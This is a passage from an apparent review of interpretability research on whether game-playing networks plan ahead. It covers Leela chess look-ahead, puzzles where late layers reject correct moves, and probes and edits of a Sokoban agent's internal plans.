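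The study shows that play can improve a great deal with no visible growth in strategic representation, so Leela's strength alone does not prove that it looks ahead. The chess evidence is better in one respect. Jenner and colleagues' probe for the third move did far better on Leela than on an untrained copy, so chess training did create the information that the probe reads. The study's findings also may not apply to Leela, a strong player of a hard game, because they come from language models that play a trivial game poorly.

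### Tactical motifs in Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3, a chess network with the same general design as Leela's, to predict the moves that people play on Lichess rather than the output of a search. If its activations contained the same kind of tactical information as Leela's, that would show that a network can learn such information without being trained to imitate a search.

The researchers broke the activity of two middle layers of an earlier version of Maia-3 into 8,192 features, and described a sample of them by looking at the squares where each was most active. Most of the sampled features had a recognizable meaning. Some mark a piece in a tactical situation, such as an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, or an enemy king at risk of mate on its back rank. Others mark squares that matter only because of a move nobody has made yet. One marks squares where the player's knight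 could give check, and another marks squares that an enemy pawn controls or soon will.

A network could combine these features into a multi-move pattern. The knight sacrifice on g6 works when a knight can give check there, the king has no escape and a rook can reach the open file, and Maia-3 has features for conditions much like these. A network can therefore represent future squares through fairly simple facts about where pieces can go. But a network that looked ahead would need the same facts to decide which moves to examine, so the features are consistent with either look-ahead or pattern recognition. Strong players also look ahead, and a network that predicts their moves could benefit from doing so too. Monroe and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and they did not test whether editing the features changes the predicted moves.

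Some features in BT4 look more like approximations than results of a calculation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* compares features with exact rules about the position. Features that detect a single kind of piece agree with the rule every time. A feature for squares where the opponent's queen threatens immediate mate is right only 67% of the time and is active on just 10% of such squares. Another feature marks squares where an opposing rook or queen could give check within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way. It is right 98% of the time, but it counts the obstacles instead of calculating whether they would move.

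Low scores do not prove that the network relies on crude rules, because they can also mean that the researchers described a feature badly or that the network uses several narrower features instead of one. Testing the same features on rare positions would help. If a feature for mate threats failed mainly in unusual positions, that would suggest a learned pattern, while if it depended on whether each reply was actually legal, that would suggest something closer to calculation.

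### Experiments that would separate the readings

Du's check on channel 118 would be easy to repeat in chess. An experimenter could take the puzzle with the sacrifice on g6, remove the knight, and compare the activations on h4 with those in the original position. If the activations hardly changed, they would encode a fact about the rook and the file that holds with or without the knight. If they changed according to whether the sacrifice was available, and only that part of the activations affected Leela's choice, they would be much more specific to the line of play. A change alone would not show this, because removing a piece alters many facts about the position.

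The test of Leela's confidence would also be more informative on the filtered puzzles. Jenner and colleagues already have an altered version of each puzzle position, in which a small change spoils the combination. Comparing Leela's estimated chances of winning in the two positions would hold material nearly constant, which p.b. could not do by comparing different problems. Jenner offered to test predictions like this on p.b.'s data, and p.b. had a second set of puzzles from ordinary Lichess games, but neither reported a result in their exchange.

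Another easy test is to reflect positions left to right. Once neither side can castle, a chess position and its reflection are equivalent. Players castle kingside, which is White's right, more often than queenside, so reflected versions of common attacks are rarer in training. A network with general look-ahead should lose little strength on them. But equal strength would not be enough to show general look-ahead, because a network can handle equivalent patterns separately, as Leela Zero does with the four directions of a ladder in Go. The experimenter would also have to check whether the network uses the same attention heads on both sides of the board.

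To test whether the ability transfers to a new goal, p.b. proposed fine-tuning Leela on helpmates, in which Black helps White checkmate Black's own king. The rules for moving pieces and for checkmate stay the same, but most of what Leela has learned about good replies becomes useless or harmful. If Leela has an algorithm for looking ahead, p.b. expects it to adapt much faster than a network that relies on stored patterns.

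Jenner also expects Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of knowledge closer to pattern recognition, so speed alone would not show which view is right. A better comparison would be a network of the same size that had learned only which squares pieces attack and which moves are legal. If Leela learned helpmates no faster than that network, its advantage over a new network would come from this basic knowledge. If it learned much faster, and the heads that link later moves to the first one were involved, that would favor a reusable form of look-ahead. Even then, as p.b. admits, the result would be hard to interpret because Leela's look-ahead may be built around hostile replies.

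Controlling the training data would give the clearest answer. Researchers could train two identical networks, one on all the games and one on the same games with every instance of a particular combination removed, such as an apparent rook mate that fails because a bishop drops back to block it. The first network's performance would show how well the design can handle the combination, and any gap between the two would measure how much that ability depends on examples. Researchers could then remove progressively wider families of positions, from mates blocked on one square to all blocked mates, to measure the breadth that Jenner and p.b. argue about.

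Such an experiment is practical with small networks. Monroe and colleagues trained chess transformers with about 4 million parameters in roughly four days each on a single graphics processor. The best of these solved 64% of a standard set of puzzles, far fewer than their large network did. A small network might fail on the missing combination because it is too weak to look ahead at all, so after a negative result the experiment would need to be repeated with a network closer to Leela's size.

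## When the network finds the right move and plays another

Even if Leela looks ahead in some positions, this may not decide which move it plays. The middle layers could compute a winning line while later layers still give another move the highest probability. Jenner and colleagues could not have observed this because they studied only puzzles that Leela solves, but Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that it gets wrong.

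In one of these, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen, and every other move loses. If Leela stopped computing after layer 12, it would give the capture a probability of 88%. That probability falls to 31% after layer 13 and 6% at the output. Leela instead chooses to retreat the queen to c8, with a probability of 37%, which leaves Black worse off by the equivalent of almost five pawns.

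### Reading a move from every layer

Each attention or MLP step in Leela adds its result to the lists of numbers for the 64 squares, and the network then rescales the total. Sandmann and colleagues adapt the logit lens, a technique for language models, to this design. To find the preferred move after layer 10, for example, they run the network normally through that layer, then replace each later step's result with zeros but keep the rescaling. They pass the final lists to the usual policy output.

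The policy output was trained only on the last layer's activations, so it might give misleading results when applied to earlier layers. Some researchers train a separate decoder for each layer to reproduce the network's final answer, but this would tend to hide the earlier layers' disagreements with that answer, which Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study. They left the policy output unchanged and checked whether its results for each layer made sense as chess by having the layers play each other in a tournament.

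The moves read after layer 5 earned a rating of 993, and those after layer 10 earned 1082, so the layers in between add little playing strength. The rating then rises to 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 at the output. On Lichess, a bot playing layer 10's moves reached a rapid rating of 1008, compared with 2237 for the full network.

The last layer alone adds about 600 rating points. A player rated 600 points below its opponent would be expected to score about 3%. So if the last layer rejects some winning moves, it must also correct many more bad ones.

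### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move is the top choice after some earlier layer but not at the output. They filtered for these puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had. The weak network had to give the correct first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%. Leela also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% when its turn came, so that it would continue correctly if it played the first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves under the same kind of filter.

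In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material balance drops below its starting value at some point. In 68.3%, Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move, which neither captures nor gives check. The switch to quiet moves is more informative than the share of sacrifices, because this kind of filter favors sacrifices but doesn't require the replacement to be quiet.

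A correct move could also rank first at some layer by chance, since there are 15 readings before the output. The early layers strongly favor captures. In the example, the capture on f1 already has 46% after the first layer, and the three moves ranked below it are also queen captures. One layer is very unlikely to have calculated a mate. The later change is better evidence of a solution. Between layers 11 and 12, the capture on f1 rises from 60% to 88%, while a rival capture on h2 falls from 23% to 3%.

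Sandmann and colleagues also found that in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so the last MLP step must displace it. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but studied the causes in only one.

### Repeating the look-ahead tests

One possible explanation is that look-ahead fails in these positions, and the correct move ranks first earlier only because of simple rules. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the original study's three main tests: patching the third move's target square, cutting the link in attention head L12H12, and reading the third move with a probe.

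The patching results follow the same pattern as on solved puzzles. Patching the third move's target square has the most effect in the middle and late layers, and the effect fades after layer 11. In 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles that could be tested, patching this square lowered the log odds of the correct move further than 95% of patches to random squares did.

In more than 10% of forgotten puzzles, zeroing the L12H12 weight from the third move's target to the first move's target lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. In 61.6%, this single weight had a larger effect than the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the example, zeroing it cut the final probability of the capture on f1 from 5.8% to 1.0%.

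The effects are somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues attribute to the lower starting probabilities. This is plausible because, in the puzzles for which they list every move, Leela hardly ever gives a legal move a probability below about 0.2%, so a move that starts lower can't fall as far. The correct move has a median probability of 15.9% in forgotten puzzles and 79.5% in solved ones. A fall to 0.2% would lower the log odds by about 4.5 in forgotten puzzles and 7.6 in solved ones.

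On forgotten puzzles, the probe identified the third move's target square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a randomly initialized network also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves. There were also only about a third as many forgotten puzzles to train the probes on.

This result helps clarify whether the probe reads the best third move or the one Leela is going to play, which the original study left open. In forgotten puzzles, Leela doesn't start the correct line, but its activations still contain information about how that line continues. However, the probe receives the correct first move's target square, so it may be reading what Leela would do after that move.

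None of this shows that the look-ahead mechanism caused the correct move to be ranked first. To test that more directly, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles where the patching effect is present and the correct move ranks first after layer 13. Cutting the single L12H12 weight removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights. When they also cut the corresponding weight in L13H3, which partly does the same job, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for similar cuts elsewhere in the two heads.

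In more than half of these puzzles, the correct move still ranks first without either link. Sandmann and colleagues treat the percentages as lower bounds because the information can travel by other routes. Simpler rules, such as the early preference for captures, may also be enough to keep the correct move first in many of the remaining puzzles. The tests make a complete failure of the mechanism unlikely, but they show that it was needed for the earlier choice in only a minority of cases.

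### A late shift toward safe play

Sandmann and colleagues propose that the late layers favor safe moves, and that this preference outweighs the solution. They measured it with evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine that scored positions with hand-written formulas. Four of these terms concern safety: the security of each player's king and the threats each player makes. For each term c, they calculated how much it would change on average if Leela chose its move at random according to the probabilities after layer ℓ:

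Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)]

Here s is the position, s_m is the position after move m, and π_ℓ(m) is the probability of m after layer ℓ. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favored moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The later layers gave more weight to protecting Leela's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This shift coincides with the large rise in playing strength, so it probably helps Leela's play overall. The shift doesn't show that caution causes the forgotten puzzles, because many other things change in the same layers.

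To test the cause, they steered the network. For each term, they calculated the direction in the activations that would most increase the output's preference for it, averaged over ordinary positions, and added that direction to all 64 squares after a chosen layer:

h′ = h + α · n · v

Here h is the activation vector at a square, v is the direction scaled to length one, n is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and α sets the strength. The best result came from an edit after layer 13, with α = −0.5, that reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on Leela's choice of move. This is a large edit, half as long as a typical activation vector.

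On 10,000 general puzzles, steering raised Leela's solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles not used to choose the steering strength. The gain was much larger than with random directions under the same procedure. With the strength fixed at −0.5, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. At the same strength, steering recovered 71.7% of the separate forgotten set, excluding the few puzzles that appeared in both collections.

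Besides helping on forgotten puzzles, steering solved 34.4% of the general puzzles in which no layer had ranked the right move first. As far as the readings show, these puzzles had no earlier solution for the late layers to override, so the edit seems to make Leela favor aggressive moves in general. This helps on puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice or a check, but it might hurt in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are bad.

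Another experiment connects steering more closely to the late rejection. When the researchers steered Leela after layer 2 toward attacking the opponent's king, they recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. In these puzzles, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds came in the last layer. If steering had mainly helped Leela find a better solution, the gain should have appeared earlier.

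The Stockfish terms may be proxies for something simpler, such as a preference for captures or checks. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each term separates such moves from other candidates. Terms that separate them well tend to steer better, with a correlation of about 0.4. But three of the four safety terms steered clearly better than this relationship predicts. The exception was the security of Leela's own king, which helped only in the last layers.

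BT4's preference for a cautious pawn capture over an immediate mate may be a similar case. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that removing White's g2 pawn from the board raises the mate's probability to 91.7%, and that removing the feature that detects the pawn has almost the same effect. This fits an explanation based on safety, but the evidence comes from only one position.

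### What the training search would have chosen

Leela learned to imitate a search, so if the search also preferred the safe move in these positions, Leela would be doing what it was trained to do even when it got the puzzle wrong.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search on each forgotten puzzle with the settings from Leela's training. The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and the correct move had the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed Leela toward the correct move. But these positions most likely never occurred in training, so Leela's choice depended on what it had learned from other positions, where cautious moves were usually right.

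They also found that in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the move probabilities after layer 13 are closer to the search's choices than the final ones are. This comparison is biased against the last layer, because a puzzle counts as forgotten only if the last layer gets it wrong. Among solved puzzles, where the selection favors the last layer, the layer 13 probabilities are closer in only 7.3%.

The effect of the error also depends on how much external search follows. The table shows how often the engine finds the correct move in forgotten puzzles when it uses the policy from the output or from layer 13.

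| Search limit (positions) | Policy from the output | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Search can correct the policy because it evaluates the position after the sacrifice, which the network usually rates as good for the player. Leela's value output gives the player an average winning chance of 75.6% after the sacrifice, compared with 21.6% before it.

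### Whether look-ahead was overruled

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead computes the correct solution and that preferences for safe play override it. The evidence for the override is stronger than the evidence for look-ahead. The repeated tests use the original study's methods, so they are open to the same objection, that Leela may recognize a multi-move pattern without calculating where it leads.

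Before the sacrifice, Leela's value output gives a winning chance of only 21.6%, which is another reason to doubt that it has worked out that the sacrifice wins. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the estimate is low because Leela would probably play a different move. They point out that a position's value should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each move. Using Leela's own move probabilities, they get an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate.

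That explains why the two outputs agree, but it doesn't fully explain the low estimate. The value output was trained on games in which a search chose the moves, and the search nearly always selects the solution in these puzzles, so an estimate of how such games would go should be much higher. Whatever the middle layers computed, the final activations don't represent the position as won. The late layers may have suppressed that information along with the move, or Leela may never have computed more than a strong indication that the move was worth playing.

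The explanation based on safety is also incomplete. The four terms come from another engine and are calculated after only one move, so they need not match anything that Leela computes. The steering direction comes from the effect on Leela's output, and researchers could calculate such a direction for almost any property of moves. The success of steering shows that pushing Leela toward riskier moves often restores the solution. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified how the network implements its preference for safety.

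If Leela relies only on patterns, the forgotten puzzles are conflicts between learned rules. Some rules favor the sacrifice because the pieces are arranged for a known attack, while others favor keeping material and guarding the king, and the second group outweighs the first in the last layers. The layer readings, the comparison with the training search and the steering results are all consistent with the first group involving no calculation.

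On either reading, finding a mechanism that supports a move is not enough to predict that Leela will play it without also knowing how strongly the rest of the network favors the alternatives. Wrong moves are also weak evidence about what Leela has computed. This applies to tests on unfamiliar positions too, where a network might find the right move in its middle layers and still fail because it ranks a safer move higher.

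## Plans inside a Sokoban agent and their effect on its actions

The Sokoban agent can continue its calculation at the next time step, whereas Leela cannot return to a good move after its last layers have rejected it. Guez and colleagues found that some of the Sokoban agent's mistakes disappeared when they gave it more time before it had to act, by holding it still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. In five trained networks tested on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, these extra steps raised the share of levels solved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory is not laid out over the board, did not improve.

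The choice of levels probably makes the effect easier to see. For the medium set, the researchers kept only levels that a small agent failed ten times with its memory wiped at every step. An agent that starts its calculation afresh at each step tends to go wrong on these levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) report a 4.7% gain from six thinking steps. This figure is in percentage points, since the agent solved 6.9% of the levels only with the extra time and 2.2% only without it. Its success rate therefore rose from 76.6% to about 81.3%. The rate fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

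Extra thinking time helps most in levels with long solutions and in levels where an early push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In levels that the agent solves only with six thinking steps, it puts its first box on a target about four steps too early when it doesn't get them. In one example without thinking steps, the agent pushes the wrong box first, then moves a second box to its target in a way that permanently blocks a third from reaching its own. After six thinking steps, it moves the boxes in an order that leaves room for all of them.

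Extra time should help an agent that plans, but it might also help one that doesn't. The agent's memory is blank at the start of a level, and its small convolutions carry detailed information only a short way at a time. Almost any calculation, even simple pattern matching, would improve as the memory fills and information about distant walls arrives. Researchers therefore looked for plans in the memory itself.

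### Reading routes from single squares

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, because its memory is laid out like the board and each push affects only neighboring squares. For each square, they looked for the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible values for each are up, down, left, right and never.

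Suppose a box stands three squares to the left of a target in an open row, and the agent is going to push it straight there. For box pushes, the probe's correct answer is "right" on the box's square and the next two squares, and "never" on the target. The answers come from what the agent goes on to do, so they are known only after the level ends. A probe trained on them predicts the agent's own behavior, including its mistakes, rather than the best solution.

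The table gives the average macro F1 of these probes, where 1 is perfect. The rows for the agent's memory cover the second of its three layers.

| What the probe reads | Where the agent will enter from | Which way a box will leave |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the agent's memory | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| A 3-by-3 block of the agent's memory | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| A 3-by-3 block of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |

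A single square of the raw board is a weak baseline, because knowing whether it holds a wall, a box or a target is little help in predicting a direction. Using 3-by-3 blocks instead doubles the baseline's score but barely improves the probe on the agent's memory, so the agent's memory at a single square already holds most of the relevant information. Even a 3-by-3 block covers only a small part of most routes, so the gap between the memory probe and the larger baseline shows that the agent has combined information from distant squares, but not how.

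The probes' scores also depend on what the agent has learned. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training and trained new probes on each copy. Most of their accuracy appeared early in this period, although the agent's architecture stayed the same throughout.

The agent's plan is apparently more like a map with arrows on it than a list of timed actions, such as "left in three steps' time". Probes that read a whole layer of memory, with 10,240 weights each, predicted actions up to ten steps ahead only somewhat better than probes on the raw board.

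Such a map holds only the next push off each square. As Taufeeque and colleagues point out, it does not give the order in which to move the boxes, which the agent also needs. Another of their probes predicts which box the agent will push next, with an F1 score of 0.74, so the agent has some information about order. In one level, it still fails because it puts a box on a target, takes it off to make room for another box, and repeats this indefinitely. The researchers report that such failures are rare.

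### How the plan changes while the agent waits

During five thinking steps, the agent runs its three layers 15 times without moving. Bush and colleagues read its plan after each run in 1,000 levels and compared it with what the agent later did. The match improved over the 15 runs in every layer. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same improvement in their copy of the agent, and the routes it represented also got longer.

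A plan that matches the agent's behavior more closely isn't necessarily a better plan. If the agent follows whatever plan is in its memory when it starts to move, that plan will match its behavior better than earlier ones, even if it is poor. The agent's higher success rate suggests that its plans do improve, and a set of hand-made levels links better plans to success more directly.

In these levels, a corridor leads to a box and a target at its far end. Another target lies on the corridor's entrance square, with a box beside it. The agent starts next to this nearer box and can push it onto the target for an immediate reward, but this blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues made versions with corridors 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares long. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed zero, one, two and three thinking steps, respectively.

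They also show how the plan develops in several levels with the longest corridor. At first, the plan includes the greedy push. While the agent waits, a planned path grows back from the far end of the corridor until it reaches the entrance. The agent then changes its plan for the nearer box and pushes that box out of the way.

The agent needs more time for longer corridors. This would be expected if it works out the path a few squares at a time, but not if it uses a learned pattern that covers the whole corridor at once. A chain of simple local rules, each extending the path by a square or two, could produce the same result. Whether such a chain counts as search depends on how the agent builds and compares its routes.

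Bush and colleagues also compared copies of the agent saved during training. For each copy, they counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it solved only when given five thinking steps. Copies with more readable plans benefited more from these steps, as did copies whose plans improved more during them. This is weaker evidence than the results from the corridor levels, because many abilities develop together early in training and would be correlated even if none caused the others.

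Two variants of the agent also show that a readable plan doesn't guarantee that an agent can make much use of extra thinking time. One has a single layer that it runs nine times per step, and the other has nine layers that it runs once. Researchers can read the plans of both and use them to steer the agents, but five thinking steps helped the single-layer agent solve only 0.8% more medium levels, compared with 5.3% for the nine-layer agent.

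### Forcing the agent to take a longer route

To test whether the plan affects behavior, Bush and colleagues edited it. They added the weights from a probe directly to the agent's memory at a square:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the memory at that square, and w is the set of probe weights for an answer such as "right" or "never". The researchers used hand-made levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the agent had to walk to the part of the board with the boxes, and in others it had to push a box to a target. Without an edit, the agent took the short route.

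The researchers marked the squares of the short route "never" at every step. They also kept an arrow on the first square of the long route until the agent had followed it. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The 200 levels of each kind were rotated and reflected versions of just 25 designs.

| Layer edited | Agent takes the longer path | Same, with random weights | Agent pushes the box the longer way | Same, with random weights |
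|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights had about the same overall size as the real ones. For the agent's own path in layer 3, their success rate had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across five sets of weights, so some sets must have diverted the agent often. Almost any strong disturbance along the short path may sometimes be enough to drive the agent away from it. The result for boxes in layer 3 is more convincing, even though 80.6% is lower than 98.8%, because random weights hardly ever produced the longer push.

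The researchers also tried adding only the arrow, without the "never" marks. This reduced success in both kinds of level, but much more for the agent's path than for the box's. Steering the agent's path apparently depends mostly on closing off squares, while the arrow alone has more effect on a box's path.

In these levels, the experimenters specified only the start of the long route. Arrows for much of the rest then appeared in the agent's memory, and the agent followed them. Jenner and colleagues had no comparable result for Leela.

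An edit to a later action would show look-ahead, and not just stored instructions, only if it changed what the agent does first. Another experiment by Bush and colleagues comes close to testing this. It uses 200 levels like those with the corridors, and the agent solves none of them without thinking steps. In one version, the researchers added a single arrow on the entrance square, meaning that the agent would later step through it into the corridor. They did not edit the plan for the box that the agent was about to push there.

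With this edit in layer 2, the agent often pushed the nearer box out of the way and solved the level without extra time. The arrow seems to replace the result of a calculation that would otherwise have taken the agent several steps. It also changed an action that came before the one it described, so the agent was using a represented future move to choose its present one. The two actions are only a few squares apart, and a rule against pushing boxes onto squares the agent plans to use would be enough to connect them. Such a rule is a simple form of look-ahead, since it depends on the agent's own future path and not just on the present board.

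### Interventions on difficult levels

Hand-made levels are an easy test of whether a plan controls behavior, because the agent can finish them in either of two clear ways. Taufeeque and colleagues object that most of Bush and colleagues' levels do not require long-term planning. This objection applies more to the interventions than to the probes, which were tested on ordinary computer-generated levels from the easiest set.

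Taufeeque and colleagues instead used the hard set that Guez and colleagues had built from levels a well-trained agent failed ten times. Their probes read all three layers at a square, 192 numbers in total. The probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 0.86 and predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. This means that the agent settles much of the route long before it acts on it, but not that it knows when each push will happen, since the arrow for a distant push can stay on its square until the agent gets there.

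They also edited the memory more carefully than Bush and colleagues, who added a probe's weights and so raised the score for an answer by a fixed amount, whatever it was before. The new edit raises the score only as far as a chosen level α. With α at 30, the value they used for boxes, a score of 12 rises to 30 and a score of 35 doesn't change. They report that they needed this method to see effects on the hard levels.

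The table compares how well each probe predicts with how often an edit based on it changes the agent's action as intended.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edit works, average | Edit works, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's own moves | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to push | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

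Some edits are meant to make the agent push a box in a direction that would obviously ruin the level, and the agent tends to resist these. The researchers therefore calculated the best case by trying all three other directions for each push and counting a success if any of them worked without such a mistake. But three attempts will produce more successes than one, whatever the reason for the failures. If each attempt independently worked 49.3% of the time, at least one would work in 87% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% they found. The average is therefore the more useful figure, and the best case adds little evidence that the edits fail because the agent avoids bad pushes.

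An average of 49.3% is still a large effect for edits to a single square in difficult levels. The same procedure had much less influence with the other probes, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain the effect. The method may cause part of the shortfall, because the surrounding squares still contain the old route.

The result for the agent's own moves differs greatly from the 98.8% on hand-made levels. In those levels, the researchers blocked a whole path at every step, and the agent had an equally usable path nearby. On hard levels, the agent's route usually depends on which box it has to push next and from which side. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded from a few simple levels of their own that the agent follows its plan for the boxes when it has one, and relies on arrows for its own path mainly when the boxes leave the choice open. If the agent derives its path from its box plan,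 a probe could read that path accurately even though editing it would have little lasting effect.

In a nearly empty level, the researchers edited the agent's plan for four steps to favor a roundabout route. The agent made four pushes along that route, then switched to a shorter one as soon as the edits stopped. In most cases where the researchers had imposed a poor plan, the agent returned to a better one. It seems to recompute its plan as it goes rather than replay a memorized solution.

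### Pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent often walks in a small loop without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. They call this pacing, and propose that training encouraged it because it gives the agent time to plan before making a push that it can't undo.

The reward makes this plausible, but only for some levels. Six steps reduce the agent's reward by 0.6, and finishing a level adds 10. Ignoring the smaller rewards, a six-step delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points. The average gain on medium levels was 4.7 percentage points, so the agent would benefit from delaying only when its plan is poor.

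The timing of the loops fits this, since most begin in the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push can do the most damage. On hard levels, the plan is also worse when a loop begins, with an F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.68 at the same step in levels where the agent isn't pacing. The score then rises by about 0.010 per step during loops and 0.006 otherwise. This faster improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse plan has more room to improve.

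The researchers then made the agent wait instead of looping. Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the loops that would have occurred in the next five steps. In another test, they stopped the agent just before a loop and gave it as many thinking steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same course as before for at least 30 steps, the median solution length in the training levels. In these levels, the loop seems to have mattered because of the time it took.

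Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the agent with an extra action that does nothing. The original agent had to move even when it had no good move. When standing still was penalized less than moving, the new agents stood still instead of making many of their loops, and the smaller the penalty, the more loops they replaced. The total time they spent on loops and waiting stayed roughly constant. The researchers describe performance as similar across these agents, although the share of levels solved varied between about 60% and 70%.

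Together these tests are good evidence that most early loops give the agent more time to compute. They do not show that the agent detects that its plan is unfinished and decides to wait. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop reached an F1 score of only 0.31, compared with 0.13 for always answering yes. The agent might just make harmless moves until some push has enough support in its memory. Some loops also have nothing to do with planning, since once a level has become unsolvable, the agent walks in circles until time runs out.

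### Larger levels and networks without memory

Guez and colleagues trained their agent on boards with four boxes and found that its success dropped by only 3.5% on boards with up to seven. An agent that had learned whole board patterns would have trouble with boards unlike those in training. Success dropped by 18.5% for a smaller version with one layer that ran once per step.

The full agent cannot play on larger boards because its final layers accept input of only one size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced these layers with probes that read the next action at each square, then combined the results from all squares into one choice. They did not retrain the rest of the agent. On ordinary medium levels, the replacement chose the same action as the original 77.9% of the time.

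With this change, the agent solved some puzzles three to four times as large as its training levels, with correspondingly more boxes. In a public collection of levels, many of them designed to challenge people, its success depended strongly on size:

| Size of the level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than 10 by 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| More than 10 squares in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
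| More than 10 squares in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The agent solved one of the largest levels only after 128 thinking steps. The researchers also built simple levels in which the route zigzags across the board. The agent solved these at sizes up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however long it waited.

The successes show that the agent's method does not depend on a particular board size. Convolutions apply the same rules at every position, so a rule that extends a route on a small board will also work on a large one. The failures on zigzags suggest that the method has a limited range, because these puzzles are hard only because of their length. Some of the other failures may come from the replacement layers, whose outputs often differ from the original's even on familiar boards.

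A network can have a readable plan without memory. Both groups trained a ResNet, a deep convolutional network that starts from scratch at every time step, as Leela's network does for each position. Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for box pushes reached an F1 score of 0.85 on their ResNet when it read all the layers together, and 0.64 when it read only the best single layer. The plan did not improve over successive time steps, because the network could not carry it forward.

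In Bush and colleagues' ResNet, which has 24 blocks of layers, the plan instead improved from block to block. Probes for box pushes improved until about block 10, and probes for the agent's path until about block 16, so the network seems to plan the box pushes before the path. Edits could also steer the network, but they worked best in the first block, where the plan was least accurate. The researchers suggest that a plan is easier to redirect before later blocks have refined it.

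The ResNet result makes it less likely that the plans are peculiar to the recurrent design. However, a ResNet also keeps its activations laid out over the board, which makes square-by-square plans natural. A network without that layout might store a plan in a form these probes would miss.

### AI agents investigate the same question

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) used this research to test AI systems. Chung had also worked on Bush and colleagues' study. Groups of six AI agents worked in a shared research environment called Station, without web access. Du and Chung gave them a trained game-playing agent and asked whether it forms internal plans and how these plans guide its behavior. Du and Chung had divided the original paper into 11 findings, and the AI agents' reports contained an average of 8.33 of them over three runs.

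The AI agents run on models newer than the original 2025 paper, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have learned about it in training. Recall is unlikely to explain the whole result, because other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings. To the extent that the AI agents worked independently, their success suggests that the plans are not hard to find for someone who did not design the original probes. It doesn't show that other game-playing agents would have such plans, because the AI agents examined only the one they were given. They were better at training probes than at using them to steer the Sokoban agent, and they did not discover that it builds its routes from both ends.

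## How the Sokoban agent builds its plan, and whether that is search

Bush and colleagues read the agent's plan after each run of its layers. In hand-made levels, the plan's arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, sometimes on several routes at once. This resembles bidirectional search, in which a program explores from both the start and the goal until the two explorations meet. The comparison rests on selected examples, and a probe that reads the arrows can't show what produces them.

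Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights in *Interpreting learned search*, and a revised version appeared in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that a few local rules account for much of how the routes form. The network applies these rules to every square at once and repeats them three times per time step.

### Channels that store future pushes

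The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the agent's memory. Twenty of them each represent pushing a box in one direction. If a "down" channel is active on a square, the agent will push a box down when one is on that square. Ten more represent the agent's own moves in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mostly mark targets, eight hold the agent's next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

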